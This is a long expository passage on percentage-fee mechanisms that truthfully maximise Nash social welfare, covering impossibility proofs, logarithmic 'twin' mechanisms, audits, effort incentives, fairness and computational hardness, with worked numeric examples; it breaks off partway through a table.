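That outcome is necessary because agents could otherwise gain by misreporting their values. Suppose the mechanism must divide a painting and a lamp between Alice and Bob. Alice values the painting at 100 and the lamp at 1. Bob wants only the painting, so the mechanism gives it to him and gives Alice the lamp. If Alice claimed that the lamp was worthless to her, every allocation would have an NSW of zero. If the mechanism then gave her the painting and charged 90 per cent of its value, she would be left with 10 instead of 1. Any other fee below 100 per cent would fail in the same way if she valued the painting highly enough.

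Withholding everything removes the temptation to misreport but can be wasteful. When there are fewer goods than players, NSW is always zero, so the mechanism hands out nothing. Dobzinski and colleagues point out that the organiser could instead charge 100 per cent of value in exactly these cases and allocate the goods in any way, since nobody would profit from them.

### The example that defeats fixed payments

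In the proof that fixed payments fail, Alice values goods a and b at 1 and 100. Bob values them at 100 and 1,000,000 in the first case, and at 100,000,000 and 101,000,000 in the second. Maximising NSW requires giving him b in the first case and a in the second. His fees are determined by Alice's report, which is the same in both cases. If he takes a, Alice still has b, worth 100 of her total value of 101, so his fee is 1/101 of a's value to him. If he takes b, she has only a, so his fee is 100/101 of b's value to him.

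| Bob receives | Fee | What he keeps with his original values | What he keeps with his new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.99% | 99 | 99,009,901 |
| b | 99.01% | 9,901 | 1,000,000 |

Bob chooses b only if he values it more than a hundred times as much as a, since a hundred is Alice's ratio. His original values meet this condition, but his new ones don't. If he pretended to have his original values after they had changed, he would win b but keep only 1 million instead of 99 million. When Bob has his original values, Alice gets a and pays about 0.01 per cent of its value. When he has his new values, she gets b and pays about 50.2 per cent, because her presence reduces what Bob receives from 201,000,000 to 100,000,000.

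Charging a percentage breaks the impossibility proof at the step that derives weak monotonicity. That step adds two inequalities, one for each of Bob's valuations, and fixed prices cancel because he would pay the same sum for b whichever valuation was true. With a fee of 99.01 per cent, he would pay 990,099 for b under his original valuation and 100,000,000 under his new one, so the payments don't cancel.

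The percentages do cancel if we multiply the inequalities instead. Let k(S) = 1 − p(S) be the fraction that Bob keeps of the value of S. If he receives S when his valuation is v and T when it is v′, and all these values are positive, truthfulness requires

v(S) × k(S) ≥ v(T) × k(T),

v′(T) × k(T) ≥ v′(S) × k(S),

and therefore

v′(T) / v(T) ≥ v′(S) / v(S).

If the outcome changes when Bob's values change, his value for the new outcome must have grown by at least as large a factor as his value for the old one. In the example, his value for b grows by a factor of 101 and his value for a by a factor of a million, so the outcome may change from b to a. Weak monotonicity rules out this change because his value for b has risen by 100 more than his value for a.

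The fees also resolve the conflict over prices, because the price difference between b and a can now change from one case to the other. Under the fees in the table, b costs him 990,098 more than a in the first case and 99,009,901 more in the second.

### Fees as payments in logarithms

Percentage fees are closely related to ordinary payments. Suppose all values are positive, and take logarithms of what a player keeps:

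log((1 − p) × v) = log v − log(1 / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the profit, in the fixed-payment model, of a player who has value log v and pays log(1/(1 − p)). The logarithm preserves order, so the same reports maximise both sides.

Dobzinski and colleagues therefore pair every percentage-fee mechanism with a "twin" in the fixed-payment model. The twin takes the logarithms of the original values as its reports, chooses the same outcome and charges log(1/(1 − p)) in place of a fee of p. Each mechanism is truthful if and only if its twin is. With natural logarithms, a 50 per cent fee corresponds to a payment of 0.69 and a 99 per cent fee to a payment of 4.61. A 100 per cent fee would correspond to an infinite payment, which is another reason to exclude it.

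In the small example, Bob ranks the two goods in the same order in both models.

| | First good | Second good |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's value | 5 | 4 |
| Percentage fee | 60% | 40% |
| What he keeps | 2 | 2.4 |
| Logarithm of his value | 1.609 | 1.386 |
| Payment in the twin | 0.916 | 0.511 |
| Profit in the twin | 0.693 | 0.875 |

The twin of the NSW mechanism is VCG, which maximises the sum of the logged values and therefore the product of the original ones. Player i's VCG payment is

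maxₐ Σ log vⱼ(a) − Σ log vⱼ(o),

where both sums run over all players except i. This equals log(maxₐ P₋ᵢ(a) / P₋ᵢ(o)), which is log(1/(1 − pᵢ)) for the fee given above. In Bob's case, the payment of 0.511 is log 5 − log 3, because his presence lowers Alice's value from 5 to 3.

The correspondence doesn't contradict the impossibility for fixed payments, because the twin has different valuations. The logarithm of an additive valuation is not additive. If two goods are worth 1 each, each has a logged value of 0, but together their logged value is log 2 ≈ 0.69. A theorem about fixed payments and additive valuations therefore carries over to percentage fees only for valuations whose logarithms are additive. An empty bundle would also have a logged value of minus infinity, so the NSW theorem needs a direct proof.

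Cole and colleagues had already used this logarithmic argument to explain their Partial Allocation mechanism, which discards part of each player's share. They define player i's "surrogate valuation" as bᵢ log vᵢ, where bᵢ is her weight, and show that the discarded fraction acts as a VCG payment in these surrogate valuations. The fraction each player keeps equals 1 − pᵢ in the formula above. The journal version of the percentage-fee paper cites their work as its inspiration.

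They also found that Strong Demand Matching corresponds to a mechanism with money. In Strong Demand Matching, each player spends a token on the good with the highest value per unit of price, v/p. Maximising v/p is the same as maximising log v − log p, so when values and prices are measured in logarithms, the mechanism matches players to the goods that maximise value minus price, as with ordinary prices. Multiplying the prices of over-demanded goods by a common factor adds a common amount to their logarithms, as in a standard ascending auction.

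The organiser can discard part of a divisible item without measuring anyone's value for it, but cannot do this with a painting. A fee can instead take 50.2 per cent of the painting's value to its new owner, provided that someone can measure that value and collect the fee.

Partial Allocation lowers NSW by discarding goods, whereas the percentage-fee mechanism reaches the maximum because NSW counts the players' values before fees. With additive valuations over divisible goods, each player would get the same profit from either mechanism, but under the percentage-fee mechanism the organiser would collect as fees the value that Partial Allocation discards.

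### Which allocation rules percentage fees allow

For fixed payments, Roberts' theorem limits truthful rules to maximising weighted sums when players can attach any values to the outcomes. Dobzinski and colleagues use the twin mechanisms to derive a counterpart for percentage fees. Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes, that players may attach any positive values to them, and that at least three outcomes each result from some combination of reports. If percentage fees make the rule truthful, it must always choose an outcome o that maximises

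α(o) × v₁(o)^β₁ × v₂(o)^β₂ × … × vₙ(o)^βₙ

for some constants α(o) and β₁, …, βₙ.

The logarithms of the positive numbers cover all the real numbers, so valuations in the twin mechanism are unrestricted, as Roberts' theorem requires. The twin is also truthful, so by the theorem it maximises a weighted sum c(o) + Σ βᵢ log vᵢ(o), where the weights βᵢ are non-negative and not all zero. Exponentiating this sum gives the weighted product, with positive constants α(o) = e^(c(o)).

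Mishra and Sen mention a city planner who must choose between an opera house, a school and a park. Suppose a northern and a southern district value the projects as follows, and the north has twice the weight because more people live there.

| Project | Value to the north | Value to the south | Unweighted product | Product with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opera house | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
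| school | 3 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| park | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The planner builds the park with equal weights and the school with weights of 2 and 1. If she also favoured the opera house by a factor of 1.5, its score would rise to 24 and she would build it instead.

Suitable fees exist for any such rule if all the weights are positive. Player i keeps the fraction

(α(o) × Πⱼ vⱼ(o)^βⱼ / maxₐ α(a) × Πⱼ vⱼ(a)^βⱼ)^(1/βᵢ),

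where the products again leave out player i. For the school, with no bonus for the opera house, the north keeps √(2/4), or 71 per cent of its value, and the south keeps 9/16, or 56 per cent. These fees leave the north with 2.12, whereas either other project would leave it with 2. The south is left with 1.125 and would have 1 from either of the others.

When a player has zero weight, a rule that maximises a weighted sum may be impossible to make truthful. *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) corrected the converse of Roberts' theorem on this point. Its example is a rule that picks the first player's favourite outcome and breaks ties by choosing the one the second player likes least. This rule maximises a weighted sum in which only the first player counts, but no payments make it truthful, because the second player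 would misstate what she dislikes. Percentage fees don't help, because taking logs of the values doesn't change how each player ranks the outcomes. The rule must therefore break ties in a way that is truthful for the players with zero weight.

Two natural requirements leave maximising NSW as the only possible rule, apart from how it breaks ties. If the rule treats all outcomes alike, the constants α(o) must all be equal and drop out. If it also treats all players alike, the weights must be equal too. Maximising NSW plays the same role among truthful rules with percentage fees as maximising the sum of the values does among truthful rules with fixed payments.

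Percentage fees therefore cannot achieve some objectives that fixed payments can. In the example with two goods, VCG gives Alice nothing when she reports her true values of 3 and 2, but both goods when she reports 9 and 6. If she paid only a percentage of her value, she would make the higher report at any fee below 100 per cent, because she would keep part of the 5 that the goods are worth to her instead of getting nothing. So no percentage fees can make honesty optimal under a rule that maximises the sum of the values.

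Other results about fixed payments carry over to percentage fees, which relaxes some of the conditions. Mishra and Sen prove a version of Roberts' theorem for rules that treat all outcomes alike, and it requires only that values come from an open interval. If values can be any number between 1 and 1,000, their logarithms also form an open interval, so with percentage fees such a rule must maximise a weighted product. Carbajal and colleagues extend Roberts' theorem to some infinite sets of outcomes, such as all possible sizes of a public project up to some limit, with values that vary continuously with the size. Their result has a counterpart for percentage fees, because the logarithm of a positive continuous function is continuous and every continuous function is the logarithm of one.

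Neither Roberts' theorem nor its counterpart for percentage fees covers the division of goods, where players cannot attach arbitrary values to every allocation. The counterpart therefore doesn't prove that truthful mechanisms with percentage fees must maximise a weighted product when they allocate goods. When there is a single prize and the players' values for losing are known and positive, these mechanisms can use any monotone rule, including one that doesn't maximise a weighted product.

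The theorem also does not apply if the organiser may combine a percentage with a fixed sum. The organiser can then use VCG again by setting the percentage to zero. *Implementation with Contingent Contracts* (Deb and Mishra, 2014) studies these combined contracts and finds that they allow many more rules. If each player has only finitely many possible valuations, the organiser can truthfully maximise any measure that never falls when some players' values rise, as long as he breaks ties consistently. One such measure is the minimum of the players' values.

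Their simplest example needs only a percentage fee. One player values outcomes X and Y at either 3 and 5 or 1 and 2, and another is known to value them at 4 and 2. The rule that maximises the lower of the two players' values chooses X in the first case and Y in the second. Fixed payments cannot make this rule truthful. Between the first case and the second, the first player's value for Y falls by 3 and her value for X by only 2, so weak monotonicity rules out switching from X to Y. Charging her 50 per cent of her value for Y and nothing for X does make the rule truthful. In the first case she keeps 3 from X instead of 2.5 from Y, and in the second she keeps 1 from either, so she never gains by misreporting.

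Combined contracts can also maximise the sum of the values without leaving the organiser with a surplus or a deficit, which VCG cannot do in many settings. In Deb and Mishra's construction, each of n players keeps 1/n of her own value and receives 1/n of the total value the others report for the chosen outcome. Each honest player gets an equal share of the total, so she wants the total to be as large as possible.

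### Approximation ratios in the two models

Finding the allocation with the highest NSW can take an impractical amount of computation, so an organiser may have to settle for an approximation. Many truthful mechanisms with fixed payments approximately maximise the sum of the values. Taking logarithms would turn them into truthful percentage-fee mechanisms for NSW, but Dobzinski and colleagues note that this conversion does not preserve approximation ratios.

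A mechanism with a ratio of 2 applied to logged values guarantees at least half of the maximum sum of logarithms, which is a much weaker guarantee for the values themselves. Suppose the best allocation gives Alice and Bob a value of 10,000 each. The sum of their base-10 logarithms is 4 + 4 = 8. An allocation that gives each of them 100 has a sum of 2 + 2 = 4, which is half the maximum, but its NSW is smaller by a factor of 100.

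| Value to each player in the best allocation | Sum of logarithms | Half of that sum | NSW at half of the sum | Approximation ratio for NSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The ratio for the sum of logarithms is 2 in every row, but the ratio for NSW grows without limit. The ratio for the sum of logarithms also depends on the units. If Alice and Bob stated the values in the second row in units of 10,000, the best allocation would give each of them 1, and the sum of logarithms would be zero. A mechanism that guaranteed half of the best sum would then have to choose the best allocation.

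If a mechanism guaranteed that the sum of the logarithms of n players' values was within n × log r of its maximum, it would also guarantee NSW within a factor of r of its maximum. But approximation mechanisms for the sum of values usually guarantee a fraction of the maximum, rather than a limit on the absolute gap. Their guarantees also often assume subadditive valuations, and the logarithms of subadditive valuations need not be subadditive. Dobzinski and colleagues therefore design their approximation mechanisms for percentage fees directly.

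## What percentage fees require and what players keep

Percentage fees reconcile honesty with maximum NSW on two conditions. The organiser must learn what each player's bundle turns out to be worth to that player, and NSW must count that value before the fee is deducted.

### Observing the value of the chosen outcome

The players' own reports can't replace this measurement. The allocation that maximises NSW doesn't depend on the scale of a player's values, so Bob could divide all his reported values by a million without changing the allocation or his percentage. A fee on the reported value would then cost him almost nothing, and the mechanism would in effect have no payments.

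Fines for detected lies aren't enough either. In the small example, where Alice values two goods at 3 and 2 and Bob values them at 5 and 4, Bob could get the first good without fees by reporting 5 and 1. That good is worth 5 to him, as he said. He lied only about the good he didn't receive, and nobody observes its value to him.

Dobzinski and colleagues expect the organiser to learn the value of the chosen outcome in several settings. A government could license an asset for a share of the revenue and check that revenue against tax returns. It could also redistribute farmland, or move land from a strong municipality to a poorer neighbour, as Israel sometimes does. Native American tribes in the United States hold gaming rights that serve a similar purpose. Inside a large company, managers can judge what a resource has contributed to the unit that received it.

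The licence fits the model best, because a firm values it mostly for the money it brings in. Farmland produces a harvest that an official can weigh, but it may also be a family's home. A company can measure a unit's output, though the head of the unit may also care about its size or prestige.

Sharecropping needs the least information. If a tenant's value for grain is proportional to its quantity, a landowner who takes 40 per cent of the crop takes 40 per cent of its value to the tenant, without knowing what a sack is worth to her. This also holds for uncertain harvests if the tenant is risk-neutral, because taking 40 per cent of every harvest takes 40 per cent of the average harvest. For tenants who dislike risk, sharecropping has an advantage over a fixed rent, because they owe less after a bad harvest. Joseph Stiglitz analysed sharecropping in 1974 as a compromise between sharing risk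 and rewarding effort.

If the organiser cannot see part of a player's value, lying can become profitable, even when the hidden share is the same for every good. Suppose the organiser in the small example sees only half of Bob's value for whichever good he receives. The fees of 60 and 40 per cent then take only 30 per cent of his true value for the first good and 20 per cent for the second. He keeps 3.5 with the first good and 3.2 with the second, so he lies to get the first. He stays honest only if the organiser sees at least 71 per cent of his value. An organiser who knew that exactly half was hidden could double the percentages, but the fee for the first good would then be 120 per cent of its visible value.

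Deb and Mishra find that contracts combining a percentage with a fixed sum can achieve as much when part of a player's value is invisible, if the visible and invisible parts rise and fall together. Farmland may not meet this condition, because a family's attachment to a plot need not rise with the harvest.

### Hidden income and audits

Economists have studied payments of this kind mainly in auctions. Robert Hansen showed in 1985 that a seller can earn more from bids in shares of future income than from bids in cash. Suppose a licence would bring one firm revenue of 300 and another 200, and either would have to spend 100 to use it. In a second-price auction with cash bids, the stronger firm wins and pays 100, the most the weaker one could pay without a loss. If they bid percentages of revenue instead, the weaker firm can offer half and still cover its costs. The stronger firm then wins and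 pays half of its own revenue, which is 150.

In a 2013 survey of such auctions, Andrzej Skrzypacz noted that some values are objective but hard to verify, such as a contractor's cost of repairing a highway. Most of the theory nevertheless assumes that everybody can see the winner's income. In *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification*, Ball and Pekkarinen (2024) instead assume that only the winner sees it, and that the seller can check it only by paying for an audit.

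In a 2017 agreement, Cardiva Medical bought assets from another medical device developer for $100,000 at closing plus 5 per cent of net sales, with royalties capped at $7.5 million. Cardiva had to submit quarterly sales reports, which the seller could have an independent accountant check. Royalties would reach the cap at $150 million in net sales, after which nobody would have any reason to check the reports.

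Ball and Pekkarinen show that such a cap can be optimal for a seller who wants the highest revenue after audit costs. In the optimal auction, the seller audits every winner who claims to owe less than the cap, and nobody else. Higher bidders pay more cash upfront and face lower caps.

For NSW, however, a cap brings back the original impossibility. Once a royalty reaches its cap, it is a fixed sum. Suppose Alice's report determines the caps on Bob's royalties. If we multiply all of Bob's values in the impossibility example by a large enough number, every royalty reaches its cap but the best allocation stays the same. Bob then faces fixed prices, and the proof from weak monotonicity applies. To maximise NSW, the organiser would have to keep auditing income, however high it is.

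Players also have a much stronger incentive to hide income than buyers in a typical royalty agreement. A buyer who pays a 5 per cent royalty saves five cents by concealing a dollar of sales. In the first case of the impossibility example, Alice values goods a and b at 1 and 100, and Bob values them at 100 and 1,000,000. Bob receives b at a fee of 99 per cent, so he would save 99 cents on every dollar he concealed.

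### Effort

The percentage-fee model treats a player's value for a bundle as given, but a farm or a licence yields more if its owner works at it, and a fee on the proceeds weakens the incentive to work. The economist Alfred Marshall observed in 1890 that a farmer who hands over half the crop will not make any investment that returns less than twice its cost. With a fee of 99.01 per cent, an investment would have to return 101 times its cost.

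In *Moral Hazard*, Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in Uganda. The development organisation BRAC leased plots to 304 women, who all agreed to hand over half their output. After they had signed, BRAC let a randomly chosen group keep 75 per cent instead. These tenants produced 60 per cent more than those who kept half, used more than twice as much fertiliser and chose riskier crops. Another group kept half but received extra money that did not depend on output. Its output did not change significantly, so higher income alone does not explain the effect. The researchers surveyed the plots before harvest because tenants who owe a share of the crop have a reason to understate it.

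Where a tenant on the original terms produced 100 units and kept 50, a tenant on the better terms produced 160 and kept 120. Her landlord received 40 units instead of 50. Bocconi University puts the tenants' gain at 140 per cent and the landlords' loss at 20 per cent.

Reduced effort can also make honesty unprofitable. The Ugandan results are not far from what we would see if output were proportional to the share that a tenant keeps. Under that assumption, suppose Alice values two plots at 3 and 2, and Bob could produce 7 on the first or 4 on the second if he kept everything. Maximising NSW gives him the first plot, at a fee of 60 per cent. He would then produce 2.8 and keep 1.12. On the second plot, with a fee of 40 per cent, he would produce 2.4 and keep 1.44, so he understates the value of the first. (If the cost of his work rises with the square of output, it halves both figures and leaves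 their order unchanged.)

An organiser who knew exactly how Bob's effort responds to fees could correct them so that he would be honest. Bob would have to keep 63 per cent on the first plot and 77 per cent on the second, and he would still produce 37 per cent less on the first plot than he could.

Players may refuse very high fees. If using good b cost Bob 1 per cent of its value, he would spend 10,000 to keep 9,901 after the fee. Deb and Mishra mention a similar objection from the auction literature, that a winner who keeps too small a share may not make investments that the contract does not cover.

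Evidence from oil leases also suggests caution about letting reports determine percentages. *Multidimensional Auctions of Contracts* analyses Louisiana auctions in which companies bid both cash and a royalty rate. It estimates that with cash bids and a fixed royalty, the state would have earned more and companies would have developed the leases at least as often. The comparison is loose because each company chose its own rate in those auctions, whereas in the NSW mechanism a player's percentage depends on the other players' reports.

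### Fairness before and after fees

Dobzinski and colleagues give two reasons for measuring NSW before fees, though they accept that some people might find it fairer to maximise the product of profits. First, researchers who study truthful mechanisms usually ask which allocations a designer can achieve, and leave payments out of the objective. Second, people often judge whether a division of goods is fair without asking how much money each person has.

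The first reason is weaker when the objective is a product than when it is a sum. If the objective is the sum of the values, a payment moves money from a player to the organiser and leaves the total unchanged. But taking 99 per cent of one player's value reduces the product of what the players keep by a factor of 100, and the organiser's gain does not offset that loss.

The second reason is convincing for a painting bought with savings, but less so for a licence, whose whole value may be the revenue it brings. Taking 99 per cent of that revenue is much like taking 99 per cent of the licence. Similarly, a sharecropper gives up part of the harvest itself.

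In the first case of the impossibility example, the maximum NSW is 1,000. The published fee formula leaves Bob with 9,901 of his 1,000,000 and Alice with nearly all of her 1, so the NSW after fees is 99.5, about a tenth of the maximum. Without fees, giving a to Bob and b to Alice would yield a slightly higher NSW of 100, and tossing a coin between that allocation and the one with maximum NSW would yield an average of 550.

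If Alice values the goods at 1 and x, and Bob values them at x and x³, the NSW of what they keep is a fraction

x / √((x² + 1)(x + 1))

of the maximum. This is 30 per cent for x = 10 and 1 per cent for x = 10,000, and it approaches zero as x grows. With additive valuations over divisible goods, the same formula always leaves each player more than 1/e of her value, or about 37 per cent.

The organiser can avoid some of the loss by changing the fee formula. The published formula compares the other players' product with the highest they could reach if player i received nothing. The organiser could instead use the highest product they could reach while player i receives at least one good. Player i's report doesn't affect this number either. Any allocation with positive NSW gives her a good, so her fee still cannot be negative. The change multiplies what she keeps from every bundle by the same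 factor, so reporting honestly remains optimal for her.

| Alice's values | Bob's values | Maximum NSW | NSW kept with published fees | NSW kept with lower fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 | 3.46 | 1.79 (52%) | 3.10 (89%) |
| 1 and 100 | 100 and 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.5 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| 1 and 100 | 100,000,000 and 101,000,000 | 100,000 | 70,185 (70%) | 99,504 (99.5%) |

The lower fees help a great deal in two of the three cases but hardly at all in the third. If the organiser never pays the players, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee them any fixed fraction of the maximum NSW, whatever fees it charges and whatever kind of contract it uses.

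To see this, suppose a mechanism guarantees a third of the maximum Nash welfare, which means a ninth of the highest product. Alice values a and b at 1 and 100. If Bob values them at 1 and 1,000, he must get b, because that yields a product of 1,000, while giving him a yields only 100. Since Alice then keeps at most 1, Bob must keep at least 111. If Bob instead values the goods at 100 and 1,000, the best product is 10,000, and giving him b yields only a tenth of that. He must therefore get a, which is worth 100 to him. But if he reports 1 and 1,000, he gets b and keeps at least 111. An audit would not expose the lie, because b is worth exactly what he said. The same argument rules out any approximation ratio below the fourth root of x if Alice values b at x instead of 100, and Bob's values are 1 and x√x in the first case and x and x√x in the second.

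Returning the fees to the players does not solve the problem, because it changes their incentives. Refunding half of Bob's own fee has the same effect as hiding half of his income, and in the small example he would lie to get the first good. Giving his fee to Alice rewards her for raising it. In the first case of the impossibility example, she would receive 990,099. By claiming that b was worth 1,000 to her instead of 100, she could raise Bob's fee to 99.9 per cent and receive another 8,902 without changing the allocation.

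A refund that doesn't depend on a player's own report doesn't affect her incentive to report truthfully, but the organiser can't fund one from the fees. Any player can report that everything is worthless to her. NSW is then zero for every allocation, so the mechanism hands out nothing and collects no fees, but the organiser would still owe her the refund. The organiser can safely spend the revenue only on people outside the group.

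Payments between players make it possible to maximise the product of profits exactly, if that product replaces NSW before payments as the goal. Deb and Mishra's budget-balanced contract chooses the allocation with the highest sum of values and gives each honest player an equal share of that sum. Equal shares have the highest product for a given total, and a larger total allows a larger product, so no other allocation, with any payments that add up to zero, gives a higher product.

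In the small example, Bob receives both goods, worth 9 to him, and pays Alice 4.5. Each ends up with 4.5, compared with a maximum NSW of 3.46 before payments. But Alice receives no goods, and the choice of allocation again depends on the units in which players state their values. That dependence may be acceptable when the values are verified revenues in one currency. Percentage fees are also easiest to collect in those cases, so they are most practical when there is least need for a measure that ignores units.

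*On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (2025) studies the product of profits for one buyer and one seller. The profits multiplied are those each trader expects before learning their own value, and honesty has to be optimal only on average over the other trader's possible values. The mechanisms that maximise this product always achieve at least half of the highest gains from trade possible under the same conditions, but barely more than half for some distributions of values.

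The guarantee follows from the geometry of Nash's bargaining proof. Suppose the product of the two traders' expected profits is highest when those profits are a and b. Since lotteries between mechanisms are possible, any other attainable pair of profits u and v must satisfy u/a + v/b ≤ 2. Hence u + v is at most twice the larger of a and b, and so at most twice their sum.

### Menus that mix fixed and percentage fees

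Dobzinski and colleagues end by asking what a designer could achieve by attaching either a fixed or a percentage fee to each outcome. Deb and Mishra answer a related question for their combined contracts and for any other contracts under which a player's final profit rises with her realised value.

Their criterion compares a player's possible valuations while the others' reports stay fixed. Suppose a player with valuation v would get at least as much value from the outcome chosen for w as a player with valuation w gets from it. She could then earn at least as much profit as that player by claiming w, so truthfulness requires that she earn at least as much by reporting v. If a chain of such comparisons leads back to v and at least one of them is strict, her profit from reporting v would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible. A rule that produces such a cycle therefore cannot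 be truthful under any of these contracts.

When each player has finitely many possible valuations, every rule without such cycles can be implemented with a percentage and a fixed sum. Sliding scales and other more complicated contracts do not make any further rules implementable. Neither this result nor the counterpart of Roberts' theorem for pure percentage fees implies the other. Deb and Mishra also show that if every combination of values can occur and the choice between two outcomes depends only on the players' values for those two, an implementable rule must maximise some measure that never falls when the players' values rise.

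The question has a simple answer if each player faces the same type of fee for every outcome, but the type differs between players. Suppose Alice always pays fixed sums and can value an outcome at any real number, while Bob always pays percentages and can value an outcome at any positive number. Taking logarithms of Bob's values turns his fees into fixed sums. Roberts' theorem then implies that, with at least three possible outcomes, a truthful rule must maximise a weighted sum of Alice's value and the logarithm of Bob's, plus a constant for each outcome. If both weights are positive, multiplying all of Alice's values by ten can change the chosen outcome. Doing the same to Bob's values has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every outcome's score.

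This method fails when one player faces both kinds of fee. Logarithms turn her percentage fees into fixed sums, but they also turn her fixed fees into amounts that depend on her value. The general question remains open, although a menu with both kinds of fee can sometimes maximise NSW. Suppose the two goods in the small example are a licence and a painting. Alice values them at 3 and 2, and Bob at 5 and 4. Under the lower fees, Alice would pay 20 per cent for the licence and Bob 33 per cent, and either could have the painting free. The organiser would not need to know what the painting is worth to its new owner. If Alice instead valued the painting at 3 and the licence at 2, a free painting would be too attractive to Bob, and the organiser would have to offer him a bonus of 50 per cent on the licence's revenue.

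## What can be computed in reasonable time

To run the percentage-fee mechanism, the organiser has to find the allocation with the highest NSW and then, for each player's fee, the allocation that would be best for everyone else. Two players can divide 20 goods in about a million ways, and every further good doubles that number. Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Maximising NSW is NP-hard even for two players with additive valuations, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, in which case thousands of other seemingly intractable problems would have fast solutions too. (Divisible goods are easier: an organiser can quickly compute the proportionally fair allocations that Partial Allocation needs.)

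### Where the difficulty lies

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the value of every good, and all the goods together are worth T. If Alice gets goods worth x, the product of their values is x(T − x), which is highest when x is half of T. Anyone who can maximise NSW can therefore tell whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. This is the Partition problem, which is NP-hard, and *Greedy Algorithms for Maximizing Nash Social Welfare* (2018) cites it as the reason maximising NSW is hard even with identical valuations.

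An allocation close to the maximum is much easier to compute. For identical additive valuations, the greedy algorithm in that paper always achieves an NSW within a factor of 1.061 of the maximum. It takes the goods in descending order of value and gives each one to the player who has least so far. With two players and goods worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, it gives the players 7 and 5, for a product of 35, while the best split gives them 6 each, for a product of 36.

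With two players, the problem is hard only if the values have many digits. If each player spreads 1,000 points over the goods, as on Spliddit, the organiser can find the exact maximum with a table of 1,001 entries. For each total Alice could have so far, the table records the highest total Bob could then have, and each new good takes one pass through the table. With three players the table needs about a million entries, and with four about a billion. If the values have more digits, the organiser can round them first and still get as close to the maximum as he likes, for any fixed number of players.

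With many players, even approximating the maximum Nash social welfare closely is computationally hard. Early work ruled out only approximation ratios below 1.00008. *Approximating the Nash Social Welfare with Budget-Additive Valuations* (Garg, Hoefer and Mehlhorn, 2017) raised this bound to 1.069. The paper states the bound for additive valuations with a cap on each player's total, but later work treats it as also holding for additive valuations without caps. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) raised it to 1.0761.

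Viswanathan's proof uses large goods, which everyone wants, and small goods, each of which only four players want. There are two large goods for every three players, so a third of the players must get only small goods. If the organiser chooses that third well, every small good is wanted by at least one of them. If the choice is no better than random, then for a fraction (2/3)⁴ = 16/81 of the small goods, all four interested players already have a large good, and giving one of them the small good adds almost nothing. The third without large goods then share only 65/81 of the value they would get under a good choice, so NSW falls by a factor of ∛(81/65) ≈ 1.0761.

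The proof of the 1.0761 hardness bound assumed Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns labelling the points of a network so that the labels on linked points match according to given rules. It holds that distinguishing networks where almost all the rules can be satisfied from networks where almost none can is NP-hard. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by one of its models. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) summarises the proof as a reduction from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that it comes with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. The bound therefore now holds unless P = NP.

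### Why approximate maximisation can break truthfulness

An organiser might replace exact maximisation with a fast approximation algorithm and keep the fee formula. Under that formula, a player keeps an amount proportional to the product of her true value and the others' reported values, so she wants the allocation that maximises this product. If the algorithm would miss that allocation when she reports honestly, she may be able to get it by lying.

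Suppose Alice and Bob both value three goods at 18, 12 and 10, and the algorithm rounds every value down to a multiple of ten before it looks for the best allocation. All three goods are then valued at 10. Suppose it breaks the tie by giving Alice the first two, which are worth 30 to her. Bob gets 10 of the 40 he would get without Alice, so she keeps a quarter of her value, or 7.5. If she reports 18, 0 and 0 instead, she gets only the first good. Bob then gets 22 of the 40, so Alice keeps 55 per cent of 18, or 9.9. An audit would find nothing wrong, because the good she receives is worth exactly what she reported. Using the rounded values to calculate the fraction she keeps doesn't help either, since she would keep 10 by being honest and 12 by lying.

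Finer rounding reduces the incentive to lie. If the algorithm has an approximation ratio of r, then with n players, a player who reports truthfully gets at least 1/rⁿ of the most she could get by lying. For two players and a ratio of 1.01, lying can gain her at most about 2 per cent. But for ten players and a ratio of 1.445, the bound allows a lie to multiply what she keeps by about 40.

VCG can also stop being truthful when the organiser only approximately maximises the sum of the values. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) proves that an algorithm can keep VCG truthful in combinatorial auctions only if it always does as well as exact maximisation over some fixed set of allocations.

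### Maximising over a fixed range

In a maximal-in-range mechanism, the organiser fixes a set of allocations, called the range, before seeing any reports, and then always chooses the best allocation in it. For percentage fees, he also changes the fee formula so that it compares the other players' product with the highest product they could reach within the range.

The mechanism stays truthful for the same reason as before. A player's report affects neither the range nor the highest product that the others could reach within it. If she is honest, the mechanism picks the allocation in the range that leaves her with the most, and lying cannot get her an allocation outside the range. If every allocation in the range has an NSW of zero, the organiser hands out nothing and charges no fees.

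The range may also be random, as long as the organiser draws it without looking at the reports. He can also draw several ranges, merge them and choose the best allocation in the combined range. Running an arbitrary truthful mechanism several times and keeping the best result is generally not truthful.

The organiser needs a range that he can search quickly and that contains a good allocation for every possible set of valuations. Giving everything to one player is useful when maximising the sum of the values, but its NSW is zero. For every pair of goods g and h, Alice might want only g and Bob only h, so the range must contain an allocation that gives g to Alice and h to Bob.

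### A short list of allocations for a few players

Dobzinski and colleagues meet this requirement by using ranges, or sets of allocations, in which every way of dividing any given pair of goods appears equally often. For two players and three goods, four of the eight possible allocations are enough. The table shows these four for Carol and Dan. Carol values a desk, a lamp and a rug at 4, 3 and 1, and Dan values them at 12, 8 and 8. The last two columns show what each would keep after fees.

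| Dan receives | Carol receives | Dan's value | Carol's value | Product | Dan keeps | Carol keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | nothing | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| desk | lamp and rug | 12 | 4 | 48 | 6.86 | 1.71 |
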